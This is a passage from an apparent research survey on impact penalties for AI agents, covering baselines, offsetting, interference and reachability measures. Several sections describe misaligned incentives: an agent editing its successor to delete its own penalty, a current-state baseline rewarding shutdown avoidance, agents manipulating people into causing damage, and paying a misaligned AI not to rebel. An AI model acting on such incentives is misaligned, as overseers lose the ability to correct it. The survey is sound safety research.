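Failing the test also affects the robot's behaviour over time. Suppose that after Gamble's coin lands, the robot can give up 3 units of u to bring the contents back to a value of 10, by selling the surplus or buying replacements. The baseline stays at 10, and the robot recalculates its penalty from its current beliefs.

| Penalty | Before the toss: never repair | Before the toss: always repair | After the toss: leave it | After the toss: repair |
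|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected difference, μ = 1 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Variance, μ = 0.1 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Expected distance, μ = 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

(Repairing after only one of the two results is never the best plan.)

With the expected difference, the robot plans not to repair the house, because the possible gain and loss cancel. After the toss, only one of them has happened, and the contents are 10 away from the baseline either way, so the robot pays for the repair. With variance, the robot plans to repair, because that removes the spread. Once the coin has landed, v is known, so its variance is zero even if v is 0, and the robot keeps its 3 units and does not repair the house. With the expected distance, the robot plans to repair and still does so after the toss.

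Armstrong defined this fault in a post on impact penalties, *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. An agent is *time-inconsistent* between two moments if, at the earlier one, it would give up some reward to limit its own choices at the later one. Such an agent is open to a "money pump", in which its environment takes reward from it and gives nothing back. Both failing penalties make the robot time-inconsistent. Before the toss, the robot with the expected difference would give up as much as 3 units of u to make the repair impossible, perhaps by throwing away the receipts, and the owner would hate this. The robot with the variance penalty would give up as much as 7 units to force itself to repair, which the owner would welcome.

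An expected utility avoids this because a plan's value before the toss is the average of its values after each result. The best choice after heads and the best choice after tails therefore make up the best plan before the toss.

### Mean-variance choice

Economists have studied the variance version of this problem for much longer than AI researchers have. In 1952 Harry Markowitz proposed choosing investments by the mean and variance of their returns. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, write the goal as

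J = E[W] − λ · Var(W)

where W is the total reward and λ says how much the agent dislikes variance. An impact measure would use the variance of v, not of the reward, but the variance term causes the same difficulties.

This kind of choice sometimes agrees with expected utility. If the utility of W is quadratic, W − cW², its expected value is E[W] − c(Var(W) + E[W]²), which depends only on the mean and variance. *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility* (2013) cites earlier economists who observed that no other form of utility has this property. Quadratic utility is strange, though, because it peaks at W = 1/(2c), and beyond that the agent would prefer less W.

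The other case restricts the outcomes instead. Suppose W has a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean m and variance s², and the agent's utility is −e^(−αW). Its *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount it finds exactly as good as the gamble, is m − (α/2)s². Ranking gambles by this amount is mean-variance choice with λ = α/2. The certainty equivalent and the mean-variance score can differ when W isn't normally distributed. For a coin toss between 20 and 0, with α = 0.2, the agent's certainty equivalent is about 3.4, while the mean-variance score is 10 − 0.1 · 100 = 0.

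That zero means the mean-variance agent is indifferent between receiving nothing and a toss that pays 20 or nothing, although the toss can't leave it worse off. If the prize rises above 20, the agent refuses the toss, because the variance grows faster than the mean. The economist Karl Borch built a paradox on cases like this. According to *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, the paradox proves that, given two combinations of mean and variance, a rational decision-maker can't be indifferent between every asset with the first combination and every asset with the second. It doesn't rule out someone with a quadratic utility, who may prefer a smaller prize to a larger one.

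When an agent makes a series of decisions and its goal penalises the variance of its total reward W, *Bellman's principle* can fail. The principle says that the remaining part of a best plan is itself the best plan from that point on, and most methods for solving Markov decision processes depend on it. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) attribute this failure to the formula Var(W) = E[W²] − (E[W])², because the squared average is not linear in probability. They warn that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses later to keep the variance small.

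In one of their examples, an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and can then take either 0 or 1. To get the most reward while keeping the variance at zero, it takes 1 after receiving 0 and takes 0 after receiving 1, so its total is always 1. A penalty of λ · Var(W) leads to the same plan if λ is above 2. But an agent that recalculates after receiving 1 will take the second 1 as well, since its first reward is now certain and adds no variance.

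Mannor and Tsitsiklis also show that a limit on variance differs from a penalty on it. Let action a give a reward with mean and variance 0, let b give one with mean and variance 1, and let the limit be ½. An agent that can't randomise has to choose a, but one that chooses b with probability ¼ has an average reward of ¼ and a variance of 7/16, which is within the limit. With a weighted penalty, the agent would do best by always choosing a or always choosing b. This agrees with Xia and Yu's proof that a policy without randomness can maximise J, although the policy may have to remember earlier events. So a designer who limits variance instead of penalising it brings back the incentive to randomise.

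Finding the best plan can be very hard. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy reaches a given mean while keeping the variance within a given limit, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. In their proof, an agent ends with 0 half of the time, and otherwise goes through a list of whole numbers, adding or subtracting each. Because half of the runs end at 0, the total has no variance only if the other runs end at 0 too. This is possible only if the list splits into two groups with the same sum, and checking whether it does is a well-known hard problem.

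Xia and Yu's way round this is also useful for understanding impact penalties. By the identity in the previous section, the variance of W is the smallest value that E[(W − y)²] can take for any fixed number y. Maximising J is therefore the same as choosing y and a policy together to maximise

E[W − λ(W − y)²]

Once y is fixed, this is an ordinary expected utility, and standard methods can maximise it if the agent keeps track of its reward so far. Xia and Yu's algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating y. It is guaranteed to find only a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves.

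In the house example, the variance penalty is therefore a squared-distance penalty whose reference point, y, is chosen by the robot. Under Fast it picks y = 0, so an empty house incurs no penalty. If the designer instead fixes y = 10, then at μ = 0.1 Fast scores 0 and Careful scores 7.9, and the robot has no reason to go back on its plans.

### Penalties that depend on the agent's own options

Some penalties pass the independence test and still give an agent a reason to restrict its own future actions. In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button. It incurs a penalty whenever its ability to reach a red button changes, although pressing the red button is not part of its goal. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps and passes near the red one, so it carries a large penalty. A detour of 46 steps reduces the penalty but delays the reward.

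Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for more than 30 turns, losing nothing except the penalty. The red button is then far out of reach wherever the robot stands, so after one penalty for the block, it can walk straight to the blue button with no further penalty. By the post's formulas, blocking beats the ordinary direct route only if the discount factor is below about 0.9. Strangely, the robot gives up going south to the red button, which it would never have done, only because the penalty calculation includes that action.

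Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, concluded that the inconsistency comes from calculating the penalty by searching over what the agent *could* do, not from resetting the baseline at every step. If the penalty depends only on the actual state and a baseline state, and neither involves the agent's set of possible actions, it is just another reward, and the agent has no reason to restrict itself.

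He then qualified this. We can describe a robot that can't go south as having fewer actions, or as being in a state where "go south" has no effect. Under the second description, the robot is technically consistent over time, because it doesn't restrict its future self's choices and only moves into a state where some of them do nothing. The robot behaves the same way under both descriptions. Armstrong concluded that maximising a reward or a utility isn't enough to make an agent time-consistent in practice.

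A comment under *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* points out that a self-imposed block gains the agent nothing if something outside the agent calculates the penalty and assumes the agent can still take all of its original actions. The agent would have to convince this evaluator that its options had really shrunk. But if the evaluator accepts such messages, the agent might also lower its penalty by promising never to do anything with a high penalty.

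### Whether an agent would rewrite its penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge a related problem with their approach. R is not a utility function, and the AI computes it with its own probability estimates, so an AI that can modify itself might change those estimates and thereby change the penalty. They also cite a more general claim that an agent whose goal isn't a utility will try to change that goal if it can. They add in a footnote that the sum of a stable utility and an unstable one is unstable. If the same is true of penalties, an unstable R would make the combined goal unstable even if u is stable.

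Their partial reply is that an AI committed to low impact will make sure its later versions are low impact too. They don't find this fully reassuring, because a careless definition could defeat this safeguard. If the code defines the estimator as whatever comes out of a particular box, the AI can alter the box. The same could happen if R leaves out the steps that prepare the estimator's inputs.

The house example suggests that the reply can fail even with careful definitions. Just before the toss, the robot with the expected-difference penalty rates Gamble without a repair at 10, but it foresees that its later self will make the repair, which lowers the score to 7. If it can edit that later self, it can prevent the repair just by deleting the penalty. This keeps its impact at zero by its current measure, so its aim of low impact gives it a reason to delete the penalty.

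The robot with the variance penalty would make a different edit. To ensure that its later self repairs, it could replace the variance with 0.1(v − 10)², which is a stable penalty. Armstrong planned to study what unstable goals turn into when agents can modify themselves, and hoped the results would help express low impact as a utility. These two cases suggest that unstable goals do not all change in the same way, and that a designer who expects an agent to fix its own goal should first check how the measure fails.

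### Caution without leaving expected utility

A designer can avoid these problems by building caution into the utility itself. A utility is *concave* if each extra unit adds less than the one before, and an agent with a concave utility avoids some gambles without a variance term. If the robot maximised u + v, Gamble would score 20 and Careful 17. With u + √(10v), which is concave in v, Gamble scores 17.1 and Careful 17.5, so the robot would choose Careful. But to write this goal, the designer has to know that the furniture is valuable. A designer can measure distance from the baseline without knowing that, which was one of the attractions of measuring impact.

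Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) applies concavity to the resources that an AI itself controls. The proposed utility of wealth w is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

which has *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA. It never rises above 1, however rich the AI becomes. With α = 0.01 per dollar, the AI prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of controlling the whole universe. The purpose is to make it cheap to pay an AI with bad goals not to rebel. If the AI discounts future income at 10 percent a year, the $394 comes to about ten cents a day. The deal fails if the AI is more confident of a successful rebellion than of getting paid.

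Forethought's case for CARA depends partly on the independence axiom. A CARA agent maximises an expected utility, so the usual money pumps don't work against it. Rank-dependent utility, an alternative that weights outcomes by how good they are relative to the others, violates the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. A CARA agent also accepts the same bets whether it has one dollar or a million, and if it would reject each of several independent bets, it would also reject them as a package. Forethought concludes that a thoughtful AI would have little reason to abandon these preferences, even though they look unwise to us.

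Early attempts to train such preferences have had mixed results. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a description of a CARA character and trained four language models to behave as though they were reading it. They tested the models on altered versions of a benchmark of hypothetical money choices. The best-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose as a CARA agent would 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on the benchmark's format. The direct methods did as well or better on the two Gemma models. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference, and all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. Answers about hypothetical money are also weak evidence of how an agent would act with real power.

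Risk aversion about resources can't replace an impact penalty, because a robot that empties the house may lose no resources of its own. It also doesn't make an agent cautious in every sense. The CARA utility has an upper limit but no lower one, so a small chance of a terrible outcome can outweigh everything else. In Forethought's example, a CARA agent that cares only about human welfare might try to make humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something worse. Forethought advises companies not to combine CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

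### Reasons to give up linearity

The best argument for abandoning expected utility comes from the close election in the first section. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of winning if the AI does nothing, and the measure depends only on who wins. If the measure is linear in probability, the penalty for leaving the election alone is the average of the penalties for "Alice wins" and "Bob wins". At least one of those two penalties is no higher than the average, so the AI can rig the election for that candidate and incur no more penalty than if it had done nothing.

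No choice of distances or weights avoids this, because an average is never less than the smallest value in it. An expected difference handles the case, since rigging moves Alice's chance of winning from ½ to 0 or 1. But it takes probabilities before differences, which keeps the breakfast from counting and also breaks linearity. A designer who wants to ignore chaotic accidents but penalise deliberate steering must either give up independence or describe outcomes in more detail than who won.

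People do use goals that violate independence. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways to steer a single model across different levels of *conditional value at risk*, the average result in some worst share of cases. If that share is half, a certain 0 scores 0 and a certain 20 scores 20, but a coin toss between them scores 0, where an expected utility would give 10. A variance penalty also scores such a mixture too low to be an expected utility. Some theorists also question whether ideal rationality requires independence. When a reader raised Scott Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* in the comments on Forethought's proposal, Forethought replied that Garrabrant's approach probably rejects the axiom, whereas CARA does not.

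Violating independence may do little harm if the agent chooses a whole plan once and can't revise it. A cleaning robot that runs fixed code for an hour can't go back on its plan or edit its goal. It can still prefer to randomise, so fixing the plan in advance helps only with problems that arise over time. It helps less with an agent that keeps replanning or can build its own successor.

The other way out is to describe outcomes in more detail, so that an outcome includes the actions that led to it. A designer can then penalise each action by the expected difference it makes, judged when the agent takes it, compared with doing nothing from then on. The total is an ordinary sum of rewards, so the goal is an expected utility again. Rigging the election now incurs a penalty, and choosing at random between Fast and Double no longer helps, because each has its own penalty of 10. But Gamble is a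 single action with an expected difference of zero, so it incurs no penalty, and the robot still bets the furniture. After the toss, a repair would change v by 10 and incur a penalty, so if the house is empty, the robot leaves it empty. It would have planned this from the start, so it is consistent over time.

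## Choosing the world to compare with

So far, the baseline value of the house's contents has been 10, because that is what they are worth if the robot waits. But the baseline could be the house as it was on the first morning, as it would be if the robot had never acted, or as it would be if the robot stopped now, and these can differ. Suppose the robot has gambled and lost. The contents are worth 10 under the first two baselines and nothing under the third. The robot has a reason to buy new furniture if it compares the contents' value with 10, but not if it compares each action with stopping now.

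Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define three baselines, which we can write in one notation. Let s(t, k) be the state of the world at step t if the agent follows its policy for the first k steps and then does nothing. The actual state is s(t, t). The agent pays a penalty at each step for the gap between s(t, t) and one of these:

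- the *starting state*, s(0, 0)
- the *inaction baseline*, s(t, 0), in which the agent has never acted
- the *stepwise inaction baseline*, s(t, t − 1), in which the agent has acted until now but skips its latest action

### The starting state

The starting state is the easiest baseline to use, because the agent only needs a record of how things were. It works well if only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues showed what happens otherwise with a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast with or without touching the dish. Once the diner eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt on its way to the goal.

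Stopping changes that the agent did not cause is called *interference*. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) gave a formal test for it in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. The test sets the task reward to zero, so that only the impact term remains. If some policy then scores better than the default of doing nothing, the measure gives the agent a reason to interfere. The expected distance from a starting value of 10 fails this test in the family example from the second section, because locking the family out scores better than waiting.

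One deviation measure, which depends only on how easily the agent could return to the starting state, avoids interference in the sushi world by accident. The belt keeps moving whatever the agent does, so the agent can never return, and every plan gets the same maximum penalty. Naiff and Goel drop the starting state from consideration because they don't want an AI that keeps the real world from changing.

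### A world where the agent never acted

With the inaction baseline, the diner eats the sushi in both worlds, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting it happen.

This baseline has two versions. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that is present but always chooses the do-nothing action. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. The two can differ, because people may react to an AI even if it does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein would therefore put the AI in a sealed box, so that nobody outside can see whether it is active. They use the box to keep the AI's existence from having effects of its own, rather than to restrain the AI, so that only its decisions make a difference.

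Armstrong and Levinstein also need the "off" world to be possible. In their design, the signal that switches the AI on travels along a wire that runs through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the world in which the signal arrives with the world in which it doesn't. But if the signal fails, the designers will probably try again, and the "off" world will then contain a working AI. Armstrong and Levinstein mention possible ways to make the AI ignore later attempts but don't develop them.

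The more serious fault is *offsetting*, which means undoing an effect only to bring the world back to the baseline. In a second conveyor-belt world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. If the penalty for this deviation is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain, the agent loses 15 points by leaving the vase safe. If it instead puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, it avoids most of that penalty and keeps the 50 points.

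The agent does this only if the measure penalises taking the vase off the belt. A measure that counts only irreversible losses does not penalise the rescue, so the agent has nothing to offset.

Offsetting gets more dangerous with time. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent may have had a large effect long ago, perhaps before anybody gave it an impact penalty. People will have made decisions that rely on the change, and reversing it could severely harm them.

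### Doing nothing from this step on

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the next baseline includes the safe vase. The agent is penalised for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses this baseline because it doesn't penalise the same action repeatedly or penalise inaction.

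In its simplest form, though, it misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent places a vase on the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. Just after the action, the vase is intact whether or not the agent acted. When the vase breaks, the agent's latest choice makes no difference because the vase was already on the belt, so the agent incurs no penalty for destroying it.

The remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what follows if the agent does nothing more. It has four steps:

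1. Start from the state just before the action, and make two branches. The agent takes the action in one and does nothing in the other.
2. Continue both branches with the agent doing nothing.
3. Compare the branches at each later step.
4. Combine the differences into one penalty for that action.

If an intact vase is worth 1 and a broken one 0, the branches look like this:

| Steps after the action | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and later |
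|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent placed the vase on the belt | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent did nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Turner's attainable utility preservation compares the branches at a single later step. This is cheap, but it misses the broken vase if the chosen step comes too early. Krakovna and colleagues use a discounted average over all the steps:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · v(s after k idle steps), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

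With γ = 0.9, this is 1 for the branch in which the agent did nothing and 0.19 for the other, so placing the vase on the belt has an impact of 0.81. In a world without randomness, we don't have to add up the whole series. If I(s) is the state one idle step after s, then RV(s) = (1 − γ) · v(s) + γ · RV(I(s)). (The version printed in the paper multiplies both terms by 1 − γ, which doesn't match the sum.)

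### When doing nothing does harm

A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. A self-driving car with a stepwise baseline therefore compares each action with a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that it incurs no penalty for spilling coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) observe in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the inaction baseline has the same problem if the AI takes over from a human while the car is moving.

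Rollouts add another problem because they assume that the agent does nothing after its action in both branches. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout includes the jump but not the landing, so the agent is penalized for a fall it never meant to have. In the car example, one correct turn of the wheel followed by inaction may delay the crash by only a second, so both branches end in much the same wreck, with little difference to measure.

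We could compare the agent's effects with those of a more sensible default than doing nothing. A car's default could be to follow the road, but that suits only driving. In a comment, Turner suggested training a deliberately "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related idea from Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, for a setting in which an agent can hand any decision to a human. Her proposal compares how well the agent does with how well things would go if it handed over every decision, so it measures performance rather than change.

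Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives each action its own default. The paper proposes a kind of insurance for AI agents that use software tools. Before an agent acts, it pays a toll:

toll = ρ(loss if it takes the action) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default)

Here ρ is a measure of risk. The default for "send email" is "save draft", and the default for deleting a database table is to log the proposed deletion. A contract fixes these pairs in advance so that the operator can't look for the default that makes the toll smallest. After the first action, both branches follow the same stated policy, which doesn't have to be idleness, so the jumping agent would be able to land. But somebody has to write the list of defaults. Chen also stresses that the toll has no unique correct value. It depends on the defaults, the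 later policy, the risk measure and the model of the world.

Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a *safe* policy. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what happens by default, however bad that is, so that it filters out events the agent did not cause. The second view explains why the sushi eater should be left alone, and it doesn't require designers to know what ought to happen. But a baseline of pure inaction also filters out the crash that follows when a driver lets go of the wheel, even though the driver caused it on any ordinary understanding.

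### When an agent should undo its own effects

Offsetting is sometimes desirable. In the 2020 paper's example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. We want the agent to close the door behind it.

With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. From then on, the baseline includes the vase breaking. Closing the door wouldn't remove the earlier penalty, and a measure that counts changes in both directions would add a second one for saving the vase, so the agent leaves the door open and walks to the store. In the inaction baseline, the door stays closed and the vase stays intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

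*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming version. A car accelerates towards its destination, with a red light and a pedestrian ahead, and then keeps rolling unless it brakes. The agent is penalized for the pedestrian's predicted death when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so stopping would probably incur a penalty.

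A reader suggested comparing both options with the *current* state, in which the pedestrian is alive. Turner liked this baseline but replied that it gives an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now, so letting someone switch it off would count as a large change.

The table shows what each baseline encourages in the four small worlds, if the deviation measure registers the changes involved.

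| Baseline | Sushi moving towards a diner | Vase rescued from the belt | Placing a vase on the belt | Door open on a windy day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi | Leaves the vase safe | Avoids it | Closes the door |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi | Puts the vase back | Avoids it | Closes the door |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the vase safe | Has no reason to avoid it | Leaves the door open |
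| Stepwise, with rollouts | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the vase safe | Avoids it | Leaves the door open |

No baseline gives the right behaviour in every column. Vika traces this to the difference between effects that belong to the task and effects that don't. The agent shouldn't undo its rescue of the vase from the belt, because saving the vase is the purpose of the task, but it should close the door behind it, because opening the door was only a means of getting to the store. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to offset both effects, and the stepwise baseline encourages it to offset neither.

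She prefers to keep the inaction baseline and change the task reward. We reward the agent at every step while the vase is safe, rather than once for removing it. If this reward is larger than the penalty for deviating, the agent has no reason to put the vase back. She argues that we can expect a reward to describe the task, though not to list everything an agent should *not* do.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful effects of the finished task. Second, some tasks have no finished state, and the agent collects rewards along the way. Third, an agent that keeps receiving rewards after finishing its task has a new reason to resist being switched off.

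If we can't change the reward in this way, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a task reward. After the rescue, the baseline starts from a world with the vase off the belt, so the agent leaves it there. The trip to the store brings no reward until the agent arrives, so the baseline still starts from the house with its door closed, and the agent closes the door. This works only if rewards are rare. A robot that earned a point for every plate it washed would restart its baseline with every plate and behave much like one with a stepwise baseline.

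Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps at once and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for that long. The agent then has a reason to close doors it has just opened, but not to reverse changes from years ago. The comparison leaves out any effect that appears after the planned steps end.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would not undo anything the finished task causes, such as the vase surviving, but could offset everything else. This matches the examples, but it requires a reliable graph and a task with a clear end point. They leave open how to extend it to other tasks.

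The inaction baseline also has a practical disadvantage. To calculate it, the agent needs to know how many steps have passed since the start, but most learning methods assume that the current state contains everything relevant. Vika proposes either drawing one random state from the inaction rollout and using it throughout, or calculating a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole plan with inaction. The second option requires a model that predicts the results of every action, while ordinary inaction rollouts require only a model that predicts what happens when the agent is idle.

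### Responsibility for what other people do

Turner calls an agent *clingy* if it stops other people from having the effects that it avoids having itself. The agent that takes the sushi is clingy. Comparing with inaction prevents clinginess in simple cases, but not in cases where people react to the agent.

In Turner's example, a robot pushes a vase to the left, and a person then decides to break it. If the robot had done nothing, the person would have left the vase alone. The vase is therefore intact in the inaction baseline, and the robot is penalized for the person's decision. A robot that is penalized for people's reactions has a reason to prevent them, perhaps by locking people out of the room.

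Turner first tried holding the person's behaviour fixed. The robot imagines a world where it does nothing but the person acts as if they had seen it carry out its plan. If seeing the robot press one button makes a person press another, the person presses it in both worlds, and the effect cancels out. This works when nobody's actions change what others can do later. It fails with the vase, because the person can break the vase only after the robot has pushed it. In the imagined world the vase hasn't moved, so it survives, and the robot still gets the penalty.

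In Turner's final version, the robot finds, on each turn, the effects that follow only if it acts on that turn. The penalty counts only those that also appear in the actual outcome. Because of this second condition, a robot that knocks a vase off a table and catches it gets no penalty for breaking the vase. The vase would break if the robot stopped halfway, but it doesn't break under the full plan. Turner concluded that this method penalizes the robot for its own effects and not for other people's, assuming that the robot can predict both perfectly.

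The method also creates a loophole, because a robot that isn't penalized for other people's choices can threaten or manipulate someone into doing the damage. Turner described a range of options. At one end, the agent is responsible for everything that follows from its actions, which gives it a reason to take away people's freedom. At the other, it isn't responsible for anything people choose to do, which is safe only if people can't be corrupted. Someone who breaks a vase because a robot is holding them at gunpoint is reacting to the robot, and so is someone who breaks it because a robot walked past. Turner doubted that any concise rule could distinguish the two cases without a judgment about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

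*MAGIC* (2026) uses a similar comparison to measure influence in teams of learning agents. It replaces one agent's action with alternatives, holds its teammates' actions fixed for that step, and uses a learned model to predict how the teammates' futures differ. Because the teammates can react after the first step, their reactions count as the agent's influence. This seems reasonable for teaching agents to cooperate, but using it as a penalty would bring back clinginess.

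### Probabilities or counterfactuals

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the probability of each future with the AI on to its probability with the AI off. Krakovna and colleagues compare the actual course of events to a *counterfactual*, a particular course that events would have taken if the agent had done nothing.

As discussed in the second section, Armstrong and Levinstein's conditional probabilities can reflect not only what an AI causes but also events that its being on is merely evidence for, such as guests coming to dinner. The wire and the gas largely remove this problem. If random noise determines whether the AI starts, its starting carries no information about guests, just as a coin toss that assigns treatments in a medical trial carries no information about the patients. Without such a device, the AI might be penalized for events that tend to happen when it is on but that it doesn't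 cause.

When outcomes depend on chance, comparing their probabilities can miss an agent's effects. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent in a room with a vase. If the agent does nothing, a person comes in and knocks the vase over 10 percent of the time. The researchers want the agent to let this happen in those cases and to leave the vase intact in the other 90 percent. But the agent could instead keep the person out and break the vase itself in 10 percent of cases, all of them cases where the vase would have survived. The chance of a broken vase is 10 percent either way, so comparing the probabilities shows no impact, even though the agent has saved the vase in some cases and destroyed it in others.

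To catch this, Krakovna and colleagues would compare the two courses of events under the same *random seed*, the number that determines every chance event in a simulation. This also repairs the outcome-distance measure from the second section. If the contents would be worth 8 after the family's week, the baseline is 8, and if they would be worth 12, it is 12. Waiting now has a distance of 0 and the lockout has an expected distance of 2, so the robot no longer prefers the lockout, as it did with a fixed baseline.

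The real world has no seed that we can look up, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) explains the same difficulty in medicine. A trial can show how often patients do badly with a treatment and how often they do badly without it, but not how often the *same* patient would do badly in one case and well in the other. The results only set limits on that frequency. If 10 percent of vases break with the robot and 10 percent break without it, we know only that the robot destroys a vase that would have survived in somewhere between 0 and 10 percent of cases.

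Some methods estimate the missing information anyway. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for estimated harm to individuals, because an action that is better on average can still leave many people worse off. Errors in the harm estimate loosen the method's guarantee on how good the learned policy is. *Look Back* (2026) trains models to predict how an agent's observations would have changed under a different action, to separate the action's effects from luck during training. These models are easier to learn than ordinary ones when the effects of actions are more predictable than the rest of the environment. A robot might therefore learn what its arm does to a vase without learning to predict the visitors, though the method is meant to improve training, not to measure impact.

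Chaos is the main argument against counterfactuals. If an election is equally likely to go either way, rigging it for Alice changes the winner half of the time. So does a breakfast that unpredictably disturbs the voting and makes the result a fresh coin toss. A comparison that uses the same random seed for both worlds therefore gives the breakfast and the rigging the same impact. Lindner and colleagues warn that in a world this sensitive, nearly everything an agent does will look drastic, so a strong penalty will stop it from acting at all. They recommend comparing probabilities averaged over outside disturbances, which gives the breakfast no impact and the rigging a large one. In 2021 they knew of no working method that did this.

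Fixing the seed takes every chance event as given, while comparing plain probabilities takes none as given. The background facts in Armstrong and Levinstein's measure allow a choice between these extremes. A designer could include the fact that a visitor is about to walk in, so that the measure detects the effect of the robot that keeps him out, and leave out the fact that the other votes are tied, because including it would make the breakfast look decisive.

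## Choosing which differences count

An impact measure compares the agent's world with another world, the baseline, and uses a deviation measure to determine which differences count. The deviation measure can be based on a list of features of the world, the states the agent can still reach, or the goals it could still achieve.

### Features of the world

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world with an enormous number of unrelated variables. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think that a superintelligent AI would call for millions or billions of these. Two worlds that agree on every variable count as the same, even if their atoms are in different places. This is *coarse-graining*. It sorts the possible worlds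 into cells, and the measure compares how probable each cell is with the AI on and with it off:

R = max |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|, over all worlds w

Here V_w is the list of values that the variables take in world w, and X is again the event that switches the AI on. Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI estimates R itself. The definitions can be rough. For example, "the Shanghai closing numbers" could mean the signal on a certain wire, even in a world without a stock exchange. But designers have to leave out anything tied directly to X, such as the AI's own electricity use. The whole county's electricity use is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise.

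An AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to its usual value. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this, and intend the measure to stop the AI from gaining that control.

The designer has to divide variables such as air pressure into ranges, and the width of the ranges matters. Suppose the only variable is v, the value of the house's contents. If every value of v has its own cell, then Careful, Fast and Gamble all get R = 1, because under each of them v is certain not to be 10. If the cells are "below 5", "5 to 15" and "above 15", Careful gets 0 and the other two still get 1. With any weight above 2, the robot then cleans carefully, because the designer's choice of cells has settled that one broken cup doesn't matter and an empty house does.

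The formula has another problem when there are many variables. Suppose 20 yes-or-no variables come out like fair coin tosses whatever the AI does, and one more variable records whether humanity is alive. Each complete description of a world with living people then has a probability of about one in a million. If the AI kills everyone, these probabilities fall to zero, and those of the descriptions without people rise from zero to about one in a million. The largest gap is therefore about one in a million, and adding more random variables would make it smaller. Armstrong and Levinstein had expected extra variables to make the measure harder to get around.

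We can repair this by adding up the gaps over all the cells, or by comparing the variables one at a time. Naiff and Goel compare them one at a time and use the largest difference in any single feature. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of their formula could work, but don't choose one.

### What the agent can still reach

Reachability measures replace the list of features with the states the agent could still bring about. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which a box blocks the agent's path. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right. The agent could then push the box back, but would end up on the other side of it, so neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state.

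The reachability of state y from state x is

reach(x, y) = max E[γᴺ], over all policies

where N is the number of steps that the agent takes to get from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. If γ = 1, so that delay doesn't matter, it is the highest probability of ever arriving.

The simplest measure built on this is *unreachability*, 1 − reach(s, b), where s is the actual state and b is the baseline state. *Relative reachability* looks at every state, and averages the losses:

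d(s, b) = (1/n) · Σ max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0), summed over all n states y

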